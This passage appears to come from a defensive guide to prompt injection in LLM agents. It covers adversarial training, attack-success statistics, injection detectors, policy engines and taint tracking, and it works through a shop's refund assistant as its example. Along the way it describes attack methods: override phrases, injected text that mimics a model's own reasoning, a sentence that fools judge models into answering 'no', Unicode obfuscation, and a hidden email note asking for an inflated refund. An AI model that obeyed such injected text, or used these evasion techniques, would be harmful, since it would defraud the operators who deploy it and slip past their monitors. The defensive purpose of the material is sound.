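Suppliers also train models on examples that contain injections. A fixed collection has a weakness, because the model can learn to resist the patterns in it and remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI's answer is to train an attacker and several defenders against each other. One round works like this:

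1. The software starts an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results, and pauses when the defender calls a tool.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as leaking private data, and may edit one tool result or a few files. It tries drafts on the defender and revises them.
3. Automatic checks reject edits that a real outsider could not make.
4. The defender resumes the task with the final edit in place.
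5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also completes the original task.

Without the last condition, a model could become safe by refusing to work whenever a document looked odd. Using several defenders also matters because, when the attacker faced only one, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which would have taught the defender little.

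GPT-Red began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later in training, it learned to write search results that resembled the defender's own reasoning, which the defender then continued as if it had written them itself. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model's resistance to attacks and in settings withheld from that training rose above 50% in every case and reached 89% in the best case.

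Those results show that the model learned something general, since it resisted attacks that were not in its training data. But training only makes a model less likely to obey injected instructions in text similar to the training examples. It does not add a rule that the model must apply to every input. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its Gemini models to resist such attacks and reported no significant loss on normal tasks, but it also stated that no model is completely immune.

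The supplier bears most of the cost. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The disadvantage for the operator is that its protection depends on the supplier and can change whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Why repeated attempts matter

A defence that stops 95% of attacks sounds strong, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

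P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Reducing the success rate per attempt by a factor of ten means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a real gain if each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but a small one if software sends the emails.

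The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no result affects the next. The first assumption often fails for published averages because they mix easy and hard cases. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average is 5%, but after 100 attempts an attacker has succeeded in about 50% of situations, not the 99% that the formula gives.

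Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 similarly succeeded more often with repeated attempts when Anthropic tested it operating a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attack would have been practically certain to succeed long before the 200th attempt, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

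Resending the same email may also achieve nothing if the service is set to give the same output for the same input. If the shop blocks a sender after one failure, that sender's later attempts cannot succeed.

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts break the assumption in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker making unrelated attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before making the next. With the same number of queries, the second attacker succeeded more often, and the gap grew as the number of queries increased. Attackers can also practice out of the operator's sight, as happened with the vending machine. A thief who rents the same model as the shop and guesses at its prompt can make the failed attempts privately, so they won't appear in the shop's logs.

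### The agent-swarm study

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough recent test of attackers that learn. The researchers tested seven models in 100 artificial scenarios. Each scenario gives the model tools from two unrelated areas and a task that needs tools from only one. The attacker can add text to the result of the last tool call, and succeeds if the model's next step is a particular call to an unrelated tool. The function's name must match exactly and its arguments almost exactly. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model record vital signs in a health tracker.

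The attacker's goals are deliberately harmless, to test whether the model follows instructions from an untrusted source at all. If the goal were to steal data, the model might refuse because it recognises theft, even if it would follow a harmless instruction from the same source. Harmless goals suit the support assistant because a refund call isn't suspicious in itself.

Sixteen agents, in eight teams of two, search for attack wording that works. They share notes and lists of the best attempts, and begin with strategies that succeeded against an older Gemini model. Each agent can test 20 versions on the defender, so a scenario allows at most 320 queries. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every query failed, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

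| Defender | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted the maximum budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The three models from outside Google are open-weight, and nearly every attack on them succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon ranked first among the seven models tested, which included none from the GPT or Claude families. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and its other defences outside the model, so the figures measure what training alone achieved, not how well Google's finished products resist attack.

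Gemini 4 Argon lost 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and 34 in total. If each query had the same independent chance of success, the first figure would imply about 26 losses by the end. The higher count suggests that the agents improved as they learned, although some of the difference may be chance because the numbers are small.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the weaker Gemini attackers succeeded in at most about 1% of scenarios in 150 queries, and the open-weight attackers in at most about 3%. Testers working a few months earlier, before the strongest attacker existed, might have concluded that the model was practically immune. A supplier's test results can therefore go out of date even if the model never changes.

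Even 66% may be optimistic, because Kurakin and colleagues kept the attackers' list of strategies fixed for the ranking. In a separate experiment on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker began with an empty list and added each success to it as it moved between scenarios. At 150 queries, the model resisted the attack in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the list stayed empty. Criminals who attack many shops could reuse their successes in the same way.

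### Figures from the laboratories' system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks generated with the GPT-Red approach and 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the October results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two other models in the family. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved more in resistance to injection than in any other part of its safety tests for agents, and The Decoder gives the figures.

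The table shows all the results as attack success rates. Gray Swan is a security company that collects attacks through public competitions.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% | One attempt |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | One attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | One attempt |
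| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 4.20% | One attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 8.5% | Any of 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 27.0% | Any of 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% | Any of 15 attempts |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 2.6% | Any of 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 2.8% | Any of 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | A successful attack |

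These figures don't form a ranking because they measure different things. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has rates of both 0.21% and 8.5%. The first is the average over single attempts by OpenAI's attacker, and the second is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts from Gray Swan's collection works.

The two tests still disagree after their results are converted to the same units. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times as resistant as GPT-5.6 Sol. Converting Gray Swan's results to rates per attempt with the formula above gives an improvement of only about 3.5 times. This is probably because OpenAI trains its models with the same kind of attacker it uses to test them, so its test partly measures how well the model has learned that attacker's patterns.

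Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% would be fair only if both companies had used the same Gray Swan attacks, tools and safeguards. OpenAI's figure covers 1,810 selected attacks from the early 2026 competitions, with safeguards on. Results also depend on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that the attack on Opus 4.6 that often succeeded through a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the zero for Opus 5 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

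Results for the same Gemini models can vary widely between tests. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, yet their own agents broke 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, their agents broke 99% of scenarios in the main test, but only 6 of 80 in an older set of tasks with a weaker attacker, 25 queries and Google's other defences switched on.

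Comparisons within one test are still useful to an operator. Suppose the shop is choosing between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. At the rates in OpenAI's tests, 1,000 hostile emails would produce about two false refunds with Astra and 42 with Luna, or roughly $400 against $8,400. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about the previous generation that such rates describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a live service, so these figures are not forecasts. But a twentyfold difference is a good reason to test again before moving to a smaller model in the same family. The shop should also look up the card for the exact version it rents, since OpenAI had already published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) by 17 November.

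## Screening text for prompt injection

Many operators also check text before the model receives it, because even a well-trained model follows instructions in some hostile emails. An injection detector is a rule set or model that scores text for signs of prompt injection. Operators can add one without changing the model or the rest of the service, which is largely why detectors are popular. Before the shop relies on one, it needs to know how many attacks the detector will miss and how many ordinary customers it will delay.

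### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest detectors search for suspicious phrases. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) gives a full set of weighted rules. A phrase that tells the model to ignore its instructions adds 3.6 to the text's score, imitating a system message adds 3.1, and asking for encoded or disguised output adds 2.8. A prompt that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and send a secret word in Base64 scores 8.4, which is 3.6 plus 2.8 plus an extra 2.0 because the two appear together. Other rules subtract points if the text seems to discuss injection for study or defence.

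Rules are fast, and staff can see which one matched, but an attacker can avoid them by choosing other words. The hidden note in the cable email contains no instruction to ignore anything, so it would probably score close to zero.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Some classifiers only count words, giving more weight to rare ones. Most current detectors are small language models trained further to output a score between 0 and 1. Classifiers can learn the wrong cue. If the attacks in the training data come mostly from forums and the harmless text from news sites, the classifier may learn to recognise forums. To avoid this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, train their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of web pages that are identical except for the injection. They penalise the detector unless it scores the attacked page higher than its clean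 copy by a set margin.

The third type is a judge, a second LLM that reads the text and answers "yes" if it detects an injection. The service can use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" as a score. It can also include the user's request in the judge's prompt and have the judge check whether the text is meant to make the assistant do something else.

An attack can also manipulate the judge, because the judge follows instructions too. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) added a sentence to each of about 210 attacks, telling the judge that the content was verified as safe and that it should answer no. The judge then missed 81% of the attacks, up from 71%. The same sentence made two small classifiers catch far more attacks, probably because it resembles the attacks they were trained on. The share that one of them missed fell from 56% to 4%.

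A model can often recognise an attack when screening text, even if it would follow the same attack while working as an agent. Chen and colleagues ran fifteen models as agents and separately asked them to classify the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page in the classification test. A separate screening request can therefore add protection even if the same model does both the screening and the task.

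### Preparing the text

Attackers can disguise words from a detector while leaving them readable to a model. They might insert an invisible zero-width character into "ignore", or write the word in the full-width letters used in East Asian typesetting. Normalising the text before the check undoes such tricks. Akinrele and Gowda's rules apply a standard Unicode procedure called NFKC, which turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, then remove zero-width characters, convert everything to lower case and collapse repeated spaces. NFKC doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter it resembles, so look-alike letters need another step.

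The detector should also examine the text in the form the model will receive. Chen and colleagues gave models the same pages as HTML, as Markdown (text with simple formatting marks) and as the structured description that browsers provide for screen readers. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, caught 74% of attacks in its best single format and 88% when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection. However, checking three formats creates three chances of a false alarm.

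Long texts are a problem because many small classifiers can process only 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 2,000 characters of English. If the software cuts off the rest, an attacker can evade screening by placing malicious instructions past the cutoff. BrowseSafe-Guard instead divides the text into overlapping 512-token windows and uses the highest score from any window.

Each window adds a chance of a false alarm, though. The 7,940-token input in the logged example would need about 30 windows if each overlapped half of the one before. If every window had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the whole input would have about a 3% chance. A false positive rate is therefore meaningful only if its unit is given, and the shop should measure the rate per email. It can also reduce the number of windows by not screening its own system prompt.

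Customers' pictures can also contain injected instructions, such as a note to the assistant on a printed label in a photo of a cracked kettle. Optical character recognition can extract the words for an ordinary text detector to check, but it may miss faint or slanted text that the model can read. A detector can also examine the picture directly. Chen and colleagues' screenshot version of BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 93% of attacks and flagged 6% of clean screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 90% of attacks in its best text format, with many false alarms, but only about 25% in screenshots, so good results on text do not show that a detector will work well on images.

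### Choosing a threshold

The operator chooses a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. The table shows this trade-off for web pages in Markdown. The share of attacks caught is calculated from Chen and colleagues' published summary scores.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
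| BrowseSafe-Guard, standard threshold | 94% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, strict threshold | 84% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 77% | 3.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard has an advantage here because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. Its two rows can still be compared fairly with each other. Moving to the strict threshold cut false alarms by a factor of eight but let through more than twice as many attacks.

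A score of 0.02 doesn't mean that a text has a 2% chance of being an attack. Biswas set thresholds for three released classifiers so that each flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. These thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, and the attacks that the classifiers missed had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007. Sending "uncertain" texts to staff would not have helped, because the missed attacks scored as low as harmless text. For the same reason, with detectors like these, searching the shop's log for scores like the 0.34 in the earlier example would find very little.

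### When attacks are rare

Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000,000 daily model requests are attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Staff therefore get 10,094 alarms, of which 0.9% are real. In general:

Share of alarms that are real = (attacks × true positive rate) ÷ (attacks × true positive rate + harmless requests × false positive rate)

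| False positive rate | Alarms per day | Real alarms | Share that are real | Staff time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 95 | 8.7% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 195 | 95 | 49% | 1.6 hours |

Improving the true positive rate hardly changes this. A detector that caught all 100 attacks but kept the 1% false positive rate would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%.

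A live service produced similar proportions. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Perplexity, collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. The agent's classifier had flagged around 603,000 pages, and phrase-matching rules supplied about 549,000 more. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three LLMs vote twice on each page and kept only the 5.3% that received at least four of the six votes. Even if every confirmed attack had come from the classifier's flags, only about one flag in ten would have been right. The vote may have rejected some real attacks, but it would have had to reject a great many for most of the flags to have been right.

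If the shop blocked every flagged request, it would refuse 9,999 harmless ones a day at a 1% false positive rate. Blocking makes more sense for text the service can do without, such as one of several help articles.

Flagging requests for staff to review avoids refusing customers, but someone who finds one attack in every 106 alarms will probably start approving requests without reading them. Asking the user to confirm an action has the same problem, and works only if the user is the likely victim. An employee whose assistant has read a stranger's email could stop an attack if asked "Send this contract to an outside address?", but the person who sent the shop the hidden note would confirm the $200 refund.

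The shop can reduce false alarms without changing the detector if the service holds a flagged email only when the assistant proposes a refund. Suppose one email in ten leads to a proposed refund, or about 33,000 a day, and all 100 attacks are among them. Staff then get 95 real alarms and about 329 false ones, which take three and a half hours to check in total. The share of alarms that are real rises from 0.9% to 22%. This assumes the detector's error rates are the same for refund emails as for others.

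### Combining detectors in stages

Cost is one reason to use several detectors in sequence. Chen and colleagues put the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages and that of judges based on leading models at $19 to $181. Checking a million inputs of that length each day would cost $180 with the small detector and at least $19,000 with a judge. If the judge examined only the 1% that the small detector flagged, its daily cost would fall to between $190 and $1,810. A second stage also adds delay, as Gate AI's slower requests showed.

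Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms. If each had a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 90% of attacks and flag 0.01% of harmless requests. If a flag from either one were enough, they would catch 99.75% of attacks and flag about 2% of harmless requests.

Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, however. In Biswas's tests, three classifiers and a judge all did worst on instructions that were hidden in documents and changed the model's task without using harmful language, missing between 69% and 97% of them. A second detector with the same weakness would save staff time but wouldn't catch those attacks.

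Another common arrangement sends text to the second stage only when its first-stage score is middling. Akinrele and Gowda tried several versions, and one caught no attacks in any of their four tests when they limited false positives to 1%. The design also can't catch an attack that the first stage scores as clearly safe, because the second stage never receives it.

### Published scores don't carry over

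Detectors are usually compared on public collections of attacks, but those results are a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a particular service. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on text that tools return to agents. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model to produce outputs known to be harmless, then planted attacks and ran the calls again. The task sets included τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking and travel. BIPIA, an older collection, places instructions in emails, tables and code answers.

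The first column below uses each detector's default threshold. The others show the share of attacks caught when the threshold allows 1% false positives.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
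| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which caught almost nothing in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which partly explains the gap. Horizon-Labs was trained on text similar to what agents receive, and it did best on both sets of agent tasks. Its perfect score on τ-bench covers only one kind of attack, in which an instruction appears in a product's name. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless outputs as the test, which an operator can't do in advance.

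Detectors that often flagged harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too, but their rankings for catching attacks were only weakly related between the two. The shop could use published false positive rates on tool outputs to make a shortlist, then test those detectors on its own emails and tool results.

Akinrele and Gowda found the same instability when they varied the false positive limit. LLM Guard, an open-source scanner that uses the ProtectAI v2 model, caught 33% of attacks in a standard collection with false positives limited to 5%, which was better than any detector they had trained. In a harder collection, where the harmless prompts contained suspicious words, it caught 0.3% at the same limit and none at 1%. A simple word counter caught 54% in the harder collection but only 15% in the standard one. The researchers attribute its success to telltale words in the attacks.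 They trained their detectors on only 694 prompts, and some results varied greatly between repeats, so LLM Guard's drop in the harder collection is more useful to a buyer than the results for their own detectors.

Thresholds set on ordinary prompts don't carry over to documents either. Biswas set ProtectAI v2's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, but at that threshold it flagged 40% of harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to flag only 1% of those documents, ProtectAI v2 missed at least 98% of the attacks hidden in documents.

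### Over-blocking and NotInject

The harmless prompts in Akinrele and Gowda's harder collection came from NotInject, a dataset that *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced to measure over-blocking. A detector that has learned to associate "ignore" with attacks may flag an ordinary customer service email such as "please ignore my last message and cancel the order."

To build the test, Li and Liu looked for words that were much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts. An LLM and three human reviewers narrowed the list to 113. A model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the words. After checking, the test had 339 prompts. Four open-source detectors of the time each classified fewer than 60% of them correctly.

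To fix this, Li and Liu ran each token in the detector's vocabulary through it separately. A single word can't be an injection, so any token the detector flagged revealed a shortcut. They generated 1,000 harmless texts from those tokens and added them to the training data. The resulting detector, InjecGuard, did much better on NotInject.

The improvement didn't extend to tool results. Liu found that PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input tested. It gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message, "Password updated." At its default threshold, it would have interrupted 60% of AgentDojo tasks in which nothing malicious had happened.

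More recent figures vary with the detector and the threshold. At the thresholds Biswas chose, ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of NotInject prompts, two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%, and the judge flagged 2.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) reports rates between 0% and 10.6% for eight guard models, several of which flagged more prompts as the number of trigger words rose. Those guards look for harmful content in general, so a low rate doesn't show whether they catch injections. NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score.

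### Whether missed attacks work

A detector could miss many attacks and still be useful if most of the attacks it missed were ineffective. Biswas tested this by giving 210 injected documents to two small open-weight models. About 41% of the injections worked on one model and 43% on the other.

For the two larger classifiers, ProtectAI v2 and the bigger Prompt Guard 2, the attacks they missed succeeded 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for those they caught. These classifiers showed no sign of being better at catching the more dangerous attacks, and they let through 53% to 68% of the attacks that succeeded. The smallest classifier let through at least 97% of them.

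The study was small and used short documents. Many of its attacks only changed the form of the answer, such as by replacing words with emoji, and newer models might resist more of them. But a refund request also looks harmless, so the shop should take the result seriously. By the same figures, the two larger classifiers stopped between a third and a half of the working attacks.

### False assurance or a useful filter?

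The most informative test for this question used the detector BrowseSafe-Guard to screen web pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector replaced any page it flagged with a notice that it had blocked the page. Chen and colleagues gave the agent 1,024 tasks on web pages containing injections, most of them copied from real websites. If an attack failed, one model analysed the failure and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts.

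| Result | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Ordinary tasks completed on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the original injected pages. An operator could truthfully report that figure even though an attacker who kept revising the text still succeeded in 84% of tasks. Users might not notice a successful attack, because the agent also finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, such as a file or a message.

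The detector helped only modestly even against the original injections, because most of them failed without it. It prevented about 27 successful attacks in 1,024 tasks, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed on clean pages by about 68. At that threshold, it would interrupt more legitimate tasks than attacks even if half of all pages were hostile. The detector is worth using only if an attack does far more harm than an interrupted task, or if the operator accepts more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms.

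There is still a good case for using a detector. Reducing successful attacks from 4.00% to 1.37% matters to an operator who receives the same crude injection thousands of times. Evading the detector can also make an attack less effective. When Biswas had a model rewrite injections to look innocent, Prompt Guard 2 missed 99% of them instead of 59%, but the rewritten versions worked less than half as often. About one in six rewritten injections both evaded the detector and worked.

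A detector can also warn the shop of an attack. Chen and colleagues let their attacker keep trying no matter how many pages the detector blocked, but the shop could suspend refunds to a sender after a few flagged emails. The shop loses this advantage if the attacker can practice elsewhere, which is possible with several of these detectors because anyone can download them. The shop should at least not tell senders their scores or which phrase caused a flag.

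On balance, the shop should run a detector and use high scores to decide which refunds staff examine first. It should never skip another check because of a low score. The policy engine must compare the refund with the order's price even when the detector scores the email at 0.001, because many successful attacks got the same score.

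## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Suppose the detector misses the hidden note, and the model proposes a $200 refund for the $9 cable. Some injections will always get this far, so the shop also needs controls that work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. These controls run in ordinary software and work the same way regardless of the model's input.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after all the controls have run. For the support assistant as it stands, that harm is $200 per hostile email, on any order.

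### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. In an LLM service, this begins with the list of tools, since the model can't use a function that the service doesn't offer. The shop's assistant needs to search help articles, look up orders and propose refunds. It doesn't need to edit help articles or issue gift cards, even if those functions are easy to add.

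Each tool should also take as few arguments as possible. A refund function that accepts an order number, an amount and a bank account lets a manipulated model send money to any account. If the function accepts only an order number and an amount, and always refunds the card the customer paid with, no wording in an email can redirect the money.

Tools also run with the permissions of some account. Many services use one shared account that can read every customer's orders, so a manipulated model can read them too. An assistant that works for an employee should use that employee's own permissions. A customer's permissions don't allow refunds, so the shop needs a temporary credential for each case that covers only the verified sender's orders and expires when the case closes. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials and advises operators to keep long-lived ones out of the model's context.

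Permissions can't block every action an agent shouldn't take. OpenAI describes an agent that pays invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

The shop should also restrict outbound connections so that the assistant can reply only to the customer's verified address and its servers can connect only to the few systems they need. If a note then instructs the model to send order histories elsewhere, the attempt will fail.

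A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs software can reach. It matters most for agents that run commands, as Cline's did, because a single command can do almost anything. The support assistant doesn't run code written by the model, so it needs a sandbox mainly for the software that opens customers' attachments.

### A policy engine for every tool call

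These limits would still allow a $200 refund on a $9 order, because the assistant may use both the tool and the order. The policy engine has to catch that by checking each proposed call against the shop's own records. A rule for refunds could look like this:

```text
allow pay_refund(order, amount) only if
    order.customer = verified sender of this case
    order.status = delivered
    amount > 0
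    amount + refunds already paid on order <= price paid
    refunds to this customer in the past 30 days < 3
otherwise refuse, and send the case to staff
```

The fourth condition uses a running total because an attacker can get around a limit on single payments by asking for several. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, includes rules that track earlier calls for this reason. The software must also check the total and reserve the new refund in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it could check both against a total of zero and approve both.

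Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much the quality of the rules matters. They ran 156 attacks per defence on each of two small open-weight models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also tested each policy engine without a model, on 33 variants of working attacks.

| Control outside the model | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model | Variants allowed, of 33 |
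|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 33 |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 10% | 21% | 18 |
| Thorough checks on arguments | 9% | 22% | 6 |
| Permissions for the exact task | 1% | 8% | 1 |

A list of permitted tools did little on its own, because many attacks use the same tools as the user's task. The simple and thorough checks seemed equally good in the tests with models, where the attacks were fixed. But when the attacks varied the arguments, the simple checks let through three times as many as the thorough ones. An auditor who tried only a few standard attacks would not have noticed the difference.

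The last row makes the strictest policy engine look better than it is, because the researchers gave it the same list of authorised actions that they used to judge the results. All 14 attacks that got past it came from one task, in which the model had permission to write a report on a pressure reading and wrote a false one. Checking the tool and its arguments more carefully would not have stopped them.

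### The $9 cable, with and without the controls

| Stage | Shared account and a $200 limit | Narrow tools and a policy engine |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The service uses an account that can refund any order | The service creates a credential for the sender's orders only |
| The model reads the hidden note | It proposes a $200 refund | It proposes a $200 refund |
| The proposal reaches the service's code | The amount is within the limit, so the code pays | The order cost $9, so the policy engine refuses and sends the case to staff |
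| The service prepares a reply | The model leaves out the amount, as the note asked | The service sends a fixed acknowledgement |
| Result | The shop loses $200 | A member of staff reads a complaint about a cable |

The model does the same thing in both cases. If the attacker had asked for $9 in the note, the policy engine would have allowed it, and they would have got a free cable. But a dishonest customer can get one without injection, by lying about a fault. A thousand such emails would cost the shop at most $9,000 instead of $200,000, and the attacker would first have to buy a thousand cables.

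### Progent and the difficulty of writing policies

The shop can write its refund rule once because its cases all lead to the same few actions. A general office assistant is harder to restrict because sending an email can be the right response to one request but leak data in another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that the guarantees are only as good as the rules.

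Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have an LLM write the rules for each task:

1. The LLM reads the user's request and lists the tools and arguments that the task needs.
2. Ordinary software blocks every call that no rule allows.
3. After each tool result, the LLM may propose new rules.
4. A solver, which is software that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not.
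5. If they don't, the new rules take effect automatically. If they do, somebody has to approve them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of them tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. That email might trick the LLM into proposing a rule that allows this, but the solver would identify the rule as an expansion and the user could refuse it. Only 6% of updates in the tests were expansions.

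With Progent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% depended on the LLM writing sensible rules. When a person reviewed every policy, no attacks succeeded.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. Their adaptive attack was a single hand-written template that made the attacker's action look like a step somebody had already approved. They ran the whole test three times.

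| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its milder wording was less persuasive to the agent. The 2.6% may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The office tasks also lower the means, since no attack on them succeeded even without a defence. Without those tasks, the means are 6.4% for the standard attack and 4.0% for the adaptive one. Results varied little between runs, but each run used the same tasks and template. An attacker with hundreds of attempts, like the agent swarms that Kurakin and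 colleagues built, would be a much harder test.

With the defence, the agent also completed far fewer of the users' tasks, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues found little loss with a stronger model, so these drawbacks probably depend on how well the LLM writes rules. The shop can avoid them by writing its few rules by hand.

### Taint tracking

A policy engine can also check where an argument came from. Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources, copies the mark to anything the service derives from that data, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on marked data. A policy could let the refund function take the refund amount from the customer's email, up to the price in the order record, but never the bank account.

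The first task is to decide which sources to trust. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats an email assistant's tools as trusted if they fetch contacts and drafts, and as untrusted if they fetch received emails and attachments. Classifying whole tools is simple but risky, because a draft reply may quote a hostile email. The shop's order record has the same problem, since it contains both a price set by the shop and a delivery note typed by the customer. The shop should label each field separately and treat unlabelled data as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, another taint-tracking system, trusts data that someone forgot to label.

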